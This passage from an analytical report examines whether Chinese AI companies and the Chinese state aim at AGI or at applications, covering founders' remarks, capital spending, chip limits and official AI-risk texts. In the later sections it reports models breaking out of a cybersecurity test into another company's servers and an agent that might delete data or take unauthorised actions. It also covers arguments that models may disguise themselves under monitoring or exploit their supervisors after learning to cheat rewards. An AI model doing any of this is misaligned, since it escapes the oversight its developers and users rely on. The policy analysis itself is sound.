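The Low Down, a business newsletter, translated part of it but warned that Liang had not confirmed the text. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* repeats an account from Yicai, a state-owned news outlet that was itself citing a transcript. Fortune (2026) gives somewhat better support. It cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors research would come before short-term sales, and says Liang pledged in at least one meeting to pursue AGI. Liang's general message is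 therefore fairly well supported, but his exact words are less so.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang describes AGI as DeepSeek's "main quest" and puts most of the company's resources into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. He said DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little work into them, but kept them because users were loyal. He also told investors that DeepSeek had deliberately left many products unimproved.

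Liang still has a commercial plan. In The Low Down's translation, he hopes DeepSeek will earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. If technical progress stopped, he says, DeepSeek could survive as a listed company by selling access to its models. He treats this as a fallback, but it would be the main plan for a company focused on applications.

### Other founders, and what they mean by AGI

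Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), the head of Alibaba, told the company's annual technology conference on 24 September 2025 that AGI now seemed inevitable and was only a beginning. He expects AI first to learn from people, then to assist them, and finally to surpass them by improving itself. He said the resulting superintelligence would cure diseases, invent materials and perhaps make interstellar travel possible. Afra, a technology writer whose essay on the speech ChinaTalk republished, thought it was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

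Several other company figures spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the discussion. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said that AGI deserves long-term investment because it will not bring quick results. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, quoted an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang added that fear must not stop progress.

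The speakers didn't all mean the same thing by these terms. Tang said that a computer's advantages in storage, programming and search might add up to "superintelligence", but he described this as exceeding people "in certain areas", which calculators already do in arithmetic. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, connected AGI with solving rare problems for users who have searched everywhere else for help and found none. This is a demanding goal, but it also nearly describes an excellent product. Lin also said that building a foundation model is essentially the same as building a product, so he would probably reject the idea that a laboratory must choose between AGI and applications.

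Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, is also hard to classify as aiming at AGI or at applications. He said at the summit that he had once promoted self-directed learning in Silicon Valley as the most important part of superintelligence. But when the moderator asked about his plans at Tencent, he talked about giving users more value and using the company's own work as a source of data. He thought most consumers, especially in China, used chatbots as better search engines and had little need for more intelligence, while businesses would pay for the strongest model.

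Other company heads have emphasized applications. Baidu's head, Robin Li, told the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. In late 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told a group of student programmers that Americans were exploring AGI and superintelligence while China was more concerned with putting AI to work in industry. Ren's remark is close to what many Western analysts claim, but he has a commercial interest in industrial AI because Huawei sells equipment to those industries, and he cannot speak for Liang.

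Afra sees a wider "faith gap" in China, where people constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. She spent five weeks among AI companies there in August and September 2025 and found founders and researchers still watching Silicon Valley for the next breakthrough. Her conversations weren't a survey, but they suggest that a few prominent believers may not represent the people who work around them.

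### Using AI to build better AI

Chinese scientists who discuss self-improvement often have robots in mind, but Liang's account is closer to the American one. He wants each new DeepSeek model to help the company build the next one faster, and calls this the quickest route to AGI. In The Low Down's translation, he says the first goal is for the models to be useful to DeepSeek itself. The models can't yet build their successors without people, but he says they already help a great deal.

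Liang thinks the biggest obstacle to general intelligence is continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after its developers have finished training it. Today's models mostly don't do this, so an AI agent that spends a week on a company's software may start the next week with little more than its notes. Liang told investors that nobody had found a method that really works. Once someone does, he expects general intelligence to follow easily, because developers will no longer have to teach the model each skill with expensive data. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were preparing such data.

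Liang puts robots at the end of this process. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models "irrelevant" to higher intelligence, although many Chinese advocates of embodied AI see them as essential. He expects DeepSeek to reach embodied AI eventually, because people need physical help with daily life, but he thinks a system that can improve itself will make that problem easier.

Yao said at AGI-Next that self-improvement had already begun, citing Anthropic's model Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. But he saw "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Liang likewise expects no single critical point, though he thinks progress could become non-linear once AI speeds up research. If progress is gradual, developers can hope to notice a safety problem in one model and fix it before the next, but they would have less time if each model speeds up work on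 its successor.

Tang also said at the summit that he was confident 2026 would bring a major new approach, with continual learning and memory among the candidates. He wants models to criticise their own work and explain their goals, and thinks it is worth exploring whether they could become self-aware. Qian says a growing number of Chinese scientists consider self-improvement a promising path to AGI. These remarks by people at DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu are consistent with Qian's claim, but there are too few to show how common the view is.

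### What scientists say about danger

Senior Chinese scientists have discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years, mostly in Chinese. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, examines the views of Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Its author chose them partly because they are among the most outspoken on safety, so they are not typical.

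Huang wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself and surpass people. He was hopeful, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on technical defences against the risks of AGI, including models that nobody can interpret and systems that nobody can control. Logogram finds some of the paper confused. For example, it describes "consciousness" in one place as a useful ability to learn efficiently and in another as the quality that lets a machine escape control.

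Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in 2025 he argued for speeding up defences instead of slowing down AI, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than worry that the spear is too sharp. He has also said that spending on risks should match the enthusiasm for development, but doubted that this was realistic. Logogram notes that BAAI has not produced much safety research, so Huang's long-standing concern has apparently had little effect on his institute's work.

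Zhou's institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, is one of China's most active centres for safety research and has done some of the country's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. Zhou proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as ability does, so that plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. He also wants to "make safe AI" from the start rather than make AI safe afterwards. But the main example of this approach, a model called SafeWork-R1, seems to Logogram to have been trained with much the same methods as other frontier models.

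In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He meant neural networks that behave in ways their developers can't fully predict, a more ordinary problem than a machine nobody can shut down. He has also warned about the latter, and said society should restrict machines more intelligent than people. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress both problems.

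He closed the AGI-Next summit by talking about machines that might one day have experiences and consciousness, which he said people fear most. He suggested that people who run companies "may not need to think that far ahead", but that they do have to consider alignment and governance. However, he questioned whether machines should align with humans at all, since humans can be greedy and deceptive. He considers the behaviour of researchers and users the most important thing to govern.

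According to Logogram, scientists are unlikely to be saying such things to impress foreigners, because most of the speeches were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. A more likely motive is the wish to be seen as one of the world's far-sighted technologists, especially among people who took up the subject recently and have little specific to say about it. Scientists also tend not to contradict clear Party policy in public, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership is undecided.

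### Why company laboratories say less

Company heads talk about danger much less than these three scientists do. Wu's speech moves from AGI to superintelligence without mentioning any risk of losing control. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting. The AGI-Next panel's four numbered topics were how companies' strategies differ, the next technical breakthrough, AI agents and China's prospects.

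The speakers' silence about safety at these events doesn't prove that they are indifferent to it. Investors at a fundraising meeting want to know how they will get their money back, and Liang's asked most often about training on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk also cut half of the AGI-Next panel discussion, which could have included a remark about safety. Still, Liang had four hours to tell his backers about the technology he considers most important, and he apparently didn't think they needed to hear about its dangers.

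One possible reason is that Chinese laboratories believe they are behind. At AGI-Next, Tang warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, because the best American models are mostly closed and Chinese successes with open models could be misleading. Lin gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years and called that "already very optimistic". Yao was more hopeful about China's chances but thought OpenAI was most likely to find the next major approach.

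A laboratory that expects to stay behind can reasonably assume that OpenAI or Anthropic will meet the worst dangers first. Its engineers could then see human extinction as possible but distant. ChinaTalk similarly describes Liang as thinking that so much work remains that nobody needs to panic yet. But in ChinaTalk's translation of the summit, none of the panellists gives this reason for putting off safety work, so it remains an inference.

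Liang's own remarks also show a weakness in this reasoning. He sees no ceiling on what larger language models can do, and he wants to use AI to speed up research. If larger models keep improving and AI does speed up research, a laboratory that now follows others could develop models with dangerous abilities sooner than its engineers expect.

### Reasons to say "AGI"

Money is the most obvious motive. Zhipu had recently gone public when it co-hosted AGI-Next, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital for "China's AGI industry". In its introduction to Afra's essay, ChinaTalk attributed Alibaba's change of tone mainly to the company's share price, which rose on the growth of its cloud business and its spending plans. Wu ended his speech by presenting Alibaba Cloud as the infrastructure that superintelligence will need. Afra still thought he was sincere, and he could have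 been, since a person who believes in superintelligence can also see a chance to sell computing power.

Recruitment gives company heads another reason to talk about AGI. A researcher who could earn a good salary anywhere may prefer a laboratory with an ambitious goal and the freedom to pursue it. Liang told investors that DeepSeek tries to limit assigned work to half of its employees' time and lets them choose their own research for the rest. Talk of AGI makes that offer more attractive, but so much freedom is also what one would expect from an employer who wants discoveries more than products.

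The boldest statements are less likely to be attempts to win state favour. Beijing's most detailed instructions concern the use of AI, so a company head who wanted only to please officials would do better to talk about using it in factories and hospitals. Afra recalls that after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators in 2020, the share offering of its affiliate Ant collapsed and big companies stopped announcing grand visions. An ambitious speech therefore still carried some risk in 2025. Talk of practical uses is politically safe, so it reveals less about a company's private aims.

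Officials don't seem to punish talk of AGI, however, and some local governments reward it. Fortune reports that a national AI investment fund backed DeepSeek, although Liang reportedly told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk thinks he was reassuring them that he would manage their money carefully. The state fund's backing shows at least that putting AGI before profit did not make DeepSeek unacceptable to Beijing.

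People who say they believe in AGI are more credible when they have risked something for that belief or held it before it was fashionable. Liang supplied 40% of the 50 billion yuan in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to The Low Down, or about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Tang says his laboratory was doing well internationally in other areas of AI when it dropped them for large models in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Huang's article on the superbrain dates from 2015. Wu's speech came after investors around the world had begun to reward companies for talking about AGI, so on its own it is much weaker evidence of what Alibaba is trying to build.

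## Where the money, chips and products go

A company's spending is more reliable evidence of its aims than its leaders' speeches, because a chip being used to train the next model can't also serve customers. But in China, spending also reflects American export controls, which bar Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips.

### Capital spending in 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings. The four American companies in the table are Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

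| | Latest figure | Plan or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan, September quarter 2026 | Well over 380 billion yuan in three years, now under review |
| ByteDance | About $25 billion in 2025 | Between 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) and $70 billion in 2026 |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan, September quarter 2026 | Similar quarters through 2027, then less |
| Four American companies | $207 billion, September quarter 2026 | Up to $740 billion in 2026 |

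ByteDance is privately owned, so its spending figures come from unnamed sources. The company raised its planned 2026 capital spending from 160 billion yuan to over 200 billion, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* (2026). Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reported that it was also giving domestic chips a larger share of the budget. The same month, Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 and about $100 billion in 2027, though they called the numbers preliminary, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars).

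Tencent's capex shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Tencent (2025) reported capex of 13 billion yuan for the September 2025 quarter, down 24%. A year later the figure was more than six times as high, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026). An analyst who concluded from the 2025 accounts that Tencent had little interest in advanced AI would have had to reconsider within a year.

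Alibaba is the best company to compare because in 2025 it pledged a definite sum, 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 32 billion a quarter. Its capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 was 50.48 billion yuan, up 60% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. That implies 31.6 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025 ($4.4 billion at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar), so Alibaba initially kept to its pledged pace. The four American companies spent $113 billion in that quarter of 2025, an average of $28 billion each, or 6.4 times as much as Alibaba. By the September quarter of 2026 their average had reached $52 billion, on Financial Times figures relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alibaba's spending was then worth $7.5 billion, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, so the ratio had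 widened slightly to 6.9 despite Alibaba's 60% increase.

Alibaba's plans have since become less certain. In August its chief executive, Eddie Wu, intended to go "well beyond" the 380 billion yuan, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's Profit Dives 75% After Amping Up AI Spending*, and in September Alibaba announced a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. On 19 November, days after the United States tightened its chip rules again, Wu said Alibaba might lower both the target and its capital spending, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported in *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支* (2026).

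Tencent's capex for 2026 will be about 247 billion yuan if its fourth quarter matches its third. Adding Alibaba's capex at its current pace and the two estimates for ByteDance gives a total of $97 billion to $137 billion for the three companies. The four American companies plan to spend five to eight times that.

These totals leave out some Chinese spending on AI, because renting chips abroad and prepaying for computing don't count as capex. According to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), Tencent's free cash flow in the September quarter was negative 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without such prepayments. The prepayments must therefore have come to 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capex. Data centres are also cheaper to build in China.

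Not all of the American money is a bet on AGI either. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that Google's cloud business had over $460 billion of contracted work waiting in April. Part of Google's spending therefore serves customers who have already signed. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that he didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow.

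### What the state pays for

State money is harder to add up. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, from 2025, estimates with low confidence that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, roughly what the US government spends on civilian AI research. Guidance funds, which mix public and private capital, invest about $16 billion a year in companies that probably work on AI, broadly defined. In 2025 the government announced another fund, which aims to raise 1 trillion yuan and invest it over 20 years in young companies in AI, quantum science and future energy. The 20-year period suits research that pays off slowly, but the fund's terms don't require that research to be about AGI.

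RAND also lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers that subsidise computing, and a national network to pool capacity from public and private data centres. Much of the help is local. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what four analysts learned around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. It reports that local governments offer companies office space, some computing and access to senior officials. Local leaders are judged on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so a mayor has more reason to help a company that will hire 500 people next year than one with a ten-year research programme.

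### Chips at home and abroad

At AGI-Next in January 2026, Alibaba's Lin Junyang estimated that American computing capacity might be 10 to 100 times China's ("one to two orders of magnitude"). He gave no calculation, and the range is too wide to be a measurement. But the computing ratio can be larger than the spending ratio, because American companies have been buying chips at scale for longer and can buy better ones.

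Practitioners at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. One called them "less than H100", referring to a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one large computer, though the full system was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, but that Chinese companies still do most frontier training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad.

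The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A quarter would add only a third to the capacity China has at home, which would not close a gap like Lin's. But remote access matters more than its share of capacity suggests if it includes most of the chips that can train a frontier model. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips.

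In mid-November the American government moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. It therefore makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model overseas than to run a video recommender there, whichever the company would prefer.

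Tencent has already described the same effect. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026) reports that Tencent told investors its next model would take longer to train because of the chip limits. It also said its cloud revenue would not suffer, because its office agent and the models it rents to customers can run on Chinese chips. To outsiders, Tencent will look more interested in applications in 2027 even if its managers' goals have not changed since 2026.

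Alibaba was more hopeful. Wu said it was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design unit, T-Head, and expected to train mainly on them in 2027 and 2028. He also expected computing in China to be scarcest in those two years.

### Agents, cars and robots

None of the three companies publishes how much of its computing goes to training new models and how much to products. Alibaba reports a single loss for "AI labs and applications", which tripled in a year to 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026. UDN's *阿里Q3賺翻淨利躍增2.1倍…擴大AI建設 自由現金淨流出擴大* (2026) attributes the loss to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. The investment in capabilities could be research towards AGI and the app is a product, but the accounts don't separate the two.

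Tencent's WorkBuddy, an agent for office work, has over 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). That is about 10 million tokens per user, far more than anyone could read, because an agent generates text for itself as it works on a task. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users. ByteDance has also launched a phone with the manufacturer ZTE in which Doubao operates other apps, Brookings reports, while Alibaba is building agents into its shopping and payment services, and carmakers such as BYD and XPeng have added voice assistants and driving software.

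Robots are at an earlier stage. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited in Shanghai, and many expected a wave of failures and mergers within two years. Unitree, one of the best known, made about 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots in 2025 but at most 10,000 humanoids. According to Graylin and colleagues, its leaders doubted the value of humanoids until fairly recently, and it does little work on software and training. So although Unitree is part of China's embodied AI industry, it is a poor example of the scientists' plan to reach AGI by letting machines learn from the physical world.

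If China has put adoption first, it should be ahead in adoption, and it's not clear that it is. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares surveys by the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| AI use among those surveyed (McKinsey, 2025) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
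| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The surveys disagree partly because they count different things. A company with one chatbot in its marketing department counts as an adopter in the first row, even if hardly any of its staff would count in the third. China has a large lead in factory robots, but a robot arm that repeats the same weld may use no AI. The figures do suggest that the usual contrast between an America focused on AGI and a China focused on applications is too simple, since by Microsoft's count Americans are more likely than Chinese people to use AI. The AI+ initiative's targets show what Beijing wants, but they don't measure how much Chinese people have adopted AI.

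### Why cheap models are ambiguous evidence

An observer who sees only a Chinese company's products may not be able to tell whether it is pursuing AGI. One company might build small, cheap models and sell them to hospitals and carmakers because it thinks AGI is a fantasy. Another might want AGI more than anything but have only a tenth of the chips it needs. It would also build small, cheap models, because it can't train large ones, and sell them to the same customers to pay for research.

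Selling small models is weak evidence that a company doubts AGI. Suppose that nine in ten companies that doubt AGI would sell them, and that eight in ten companies that want AGI but lack chips would too. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw a company selling small models, should raise the probability that it doubts AGI from 50% to only 53%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of company usually sell small models.

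The quality of Chinese models is some evidence that their developers are not simply indifferent to AGI, since a company that wanted only to sell hospital software could have adapted someone else's open-weight model instead of training such a good one itself. In its 2026 commentary, Brookings judged that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agent tasks, probably with far less computing power. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the Shanghai collection, wrote in July 2026 that China's model developers were keeping up and "at times, leading". In 2025 Recorded Future had put the gap at three to six months. These are general judgements, and both countries have released stronger models since Brookings's comparison.

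That argument also has limits. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale "distillation", training a model on a better model's answers. If much of the progress came from distillation, a company could stay close to the frontier without paying for the research that would take it further. Cloud companies also need a strong model to attract customers, whatever they think of AGI.

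### Four observations that would help

**Who gets the scarce chips.** A company that wants AGI should be willing to make paying customers wait while it trains its next model. Lin said that meeting delivery requirements already took up the vast majority of Alibaba's computing, whereas OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. This is the most direct statement available, and it suggests a focus on applications. But delivery can include renting chips to a start-up that trains frontier models and may be pursuing AGI. According to UDN, demand for Alibaba's AI and cloud services comes mainly from AI laboratories that are training and running models.

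In 2025 Tencent used its AI chips internally before renting any out, and said that this held back its cloud business. That internal use wasn't necessarily research, since Tencent was also using AI to target advertisements and keep people playing its games. DeepSeek has the strongest claim to putting research first, but the evidence is largely what its founder reportedly told investors.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working closely together, while a chatbot can run on small groups of chips in many cities. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably give most of its best chips to one or two laboratories, but RAND found that China allocates chips to companies inefficiently. China's national computing network shares spare capacity between distant data centres, but this doesn't create a single machine that could handle an enormous training run.

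Huawei's Atlas 950 is much closer to such a machine. Paul Triolo, who saw it in Shanghai, expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecoms operators, state-owned enterprises and laboratories that need fully Chinese equipment. He thinks Moonshot would keep its main training on Nvidia chips as long as it can get thousands of them. So the clearest sign of concentration is the companies' use of Blackwells abroad, which shows that some of them save their best chips for large models but is little evidence of what the state wants.

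Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at AGI-Next that people in China "prefer to work on safer problems". Training a large model is hard, but others have shown that it can be done, so a Chinese team can expect to work it out within months. Nobody knows whether research on long-term memory or continual learning will succeed, and he thought few people in China would take it on. He blamed this caution on the economy, business conditions and culture, and also named chip-making as a bottleneck. If he is right, more chips alone would not lead to much more research on these uncertain problems.

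By August 2026, Alibaba had merged most of its AI research and product teams into a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, which Wu leads himself. This suggests a focus on products rather than on superintelligence, the subject of his speech, although a company might also merge the teams so that researchers can learn from what users do. The main counterexample to this focus on products is DeepSeek, which reportedly lets staff spend half their time on research of their own choosing. Graylin and colleagues say that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, is now partly state-owned, and owes its valuation partly to expected state support.

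The best test of whether only a lack of chips is holding a company back would be whether it starts larger training runs once it gets them. The United States could have made this test possible when it relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H100, but Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, so companies never received the full supply. Beijing's decision is still some evidence of what its leaders expect. If they expected AGI within a few years, they would have had a strong reason to take every chip on offer. Putting domestic chips first makes more sense if they expected a long contest or feared that Washington would cut them off again.

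As its spending rose during 2026, Tencent gave more computing power to renting out chips and models, which is what a company focused on applications would do. But its prepayments were partly for improving its own models, and it hasn't said how it divided the money.

A better test may come around 2028. Wu expects the supply of Chinese chips to expand after that year, and Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028. If Chinese laboratories then begin much larger training runs and take up the uncertain problems that Yao listed, a chip shortage will be the better explanation for what they are doing now. If most of the new chips go to office agents and shopping assistants, it will be much harder to argue that the laboratories wanted AGI all along.

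## What official texts say and require on AI risk

Chinese officials and Party journals often warn about losing control of AI, and their warnings became more alarming in 2026. These warnings may suggest that China is interested in AGI, since a government with no such interest would seem to have little reason to worry about controlling it. But a warning is weaker evidence than a binding rule, because it doesn't require companies to do anything about the danger.

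| Text | Force | Risks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding on companies | Forbidden content, discrimination, unreliable services |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | AI risks, in general terms |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Plan for government bodies | AI security incidents, among many other emergencies |
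| Security standard for generative AI, April 2025 | Recommended | 31 risks, mostly to do with content and users' rights |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Advice | Ten kinds of incident, such as AI-generated cyberattacks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 and September 2025 | Advice | Many, including weapons and loss of control |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Political direction | Misuse and loss of human control |
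| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Disputed | An "intelligence explosion" that threatens human survival |

China's official texts tend to be less binding on more severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that China's current measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms". That could change, since Chinese regulators have often issued advice first and later turned it into firm rules.

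### What a developer must test for

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures. A company whose model could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, is consistent with fair business practice, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

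The standard of April 2025 divides these duties into 31 risks and sets numerical thresholds for the tests. Before releasing a careers-advice chatbot, for example, a company might ask it about forbidden political subjects, then check whether it steers women away from engineering, reveals a private person's address or invents the entry requirements for a job. The standard is only "recommended", but a company that ignored it would still have to satisfy the regulator under the Interim Measures.

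These tests wouldn't show whether the same chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. They also come too late for some severe risks. The duty to register depends on a model's public influence, not its ability, so a model that a laboratory uses only on its own computers apparently doesn't need an assessment, even if it is much stronger than a popular chatbot that does.

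*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, recounts an accident at the American company OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese developer in the same position wouldn't yet have had to register the unreleased model.

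Chinese officials can examine dangerous AI abilities when they choose to. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated 15 code-writing models in 2025 and judged two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model.

Chinese regulators can also act quickly without a specific law. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry, through its vulnerability database, added that the agent might take unauthorised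 actions because of misleading instructions, bad settings or a malicious takeover.

### How severe risks entered official guidance

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, added severe risks to its guidance in September 2024, when it published the AI Safety Governance Framework with CNCERT. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as well as more ordinary problems. Zhang and colleagues find that the committee acknowledges the danger of loss of control, which they describe as an AI evading its creators, acquiring resources, copying itself and amassing power.

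In the second version, from September 2025, the committee made preventing loss of control a principle of governance and called for broader agreement on addressing it together. It also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The Carnegie Endowment sees that passage as official recognition that models inevitably absorb dangerous knowledge in training.

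In that passage, however, "loss of control" means that weapons knowledge reaches people who shouldn't have it, which could happen even if the AI obeyed every instruction. Counting mentions of "loss of control" therefore mixes this risk with the risk of AI escaping human control. Counting mentions of *anquan* has a similar problem.

A third version, dated 14 September 2026, reportedly gives special attention to autonomous agents and embodied AI, because an agent's online actions can now have physical effects. This description comes from a ChatGPT answer published in *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a translation blog, so it is poor evidence of the wording. If it is roughly right, the committee is focusing on the products that Beijing most wants people to adopt.

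Individual researchers have been more explicit about deception. Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, discusses it in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), an opinion article in the national newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Fan writes that a model with information about its training or monitoring may strategically "disguise" itself, and that a model that learns to cheat its reward system may go on to exploit the people supervising it. Fan therefore argues that guardrails around a finished model are not enough and that safety has to be part of the model's structure.

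### Planning for an AI emergency

The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes, data security and infectious diseases, among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

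One item in a list is weak evidence for that conclusion. The list also includes data security, and data theft rarely causes deaths. Because *anquan* is so broad, a local official could carry out the instruction by looking for a wave of fake videos, without considering an AI that had escaped human control.

TC260's emergency guidelines are more practical. They divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which officials already use for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics.

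Zhang and colleagues want to use these phases to prepare for much worse events. They propose that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to precautions if a model crosses one. For example, a threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The developer would test each new model for that ability and, if a model had it, restrict access and protect the model's parameters from theft.

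| Phase | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Thresholds with matching precautions; standard tests; direct channels between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; checks for suspicious requests; a watch for AI that copies itself across data centres |
| Response and rescue | Repairs; suspension of dangerous models; reports to regulators |
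| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame; revised policies; practice exercises |

Most of a frontier safety policy belongs in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a building code that makes houses fire-resistant, rather than a fire escape.

The proposal would suit Chinese officials in some ways. They already require tests before release, so they could add tests for dangerous abilities instead of creating a new system. They also wouldn't have to agree about AGI first, since an official who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still want to know whether a model can write malware that shuts down a power station.

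The main difficulty is getting companies to keep their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put the requirements into law, as California and New York have done, although those states let each developer write its own policy. Thresholds are also hard to choose. For example, nobody knows exactly which test score means that an amateur could make a pathogen with a model's help.

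### Xi's words and his interpreters

When Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control" (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). He had already asked for monitoring, warning and response systems in April 2025, and the foreign ministry had used the phrase about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. But officials and commentators build on what Xi says, so a line in his speech matters more than the same line in guidance from TC260.

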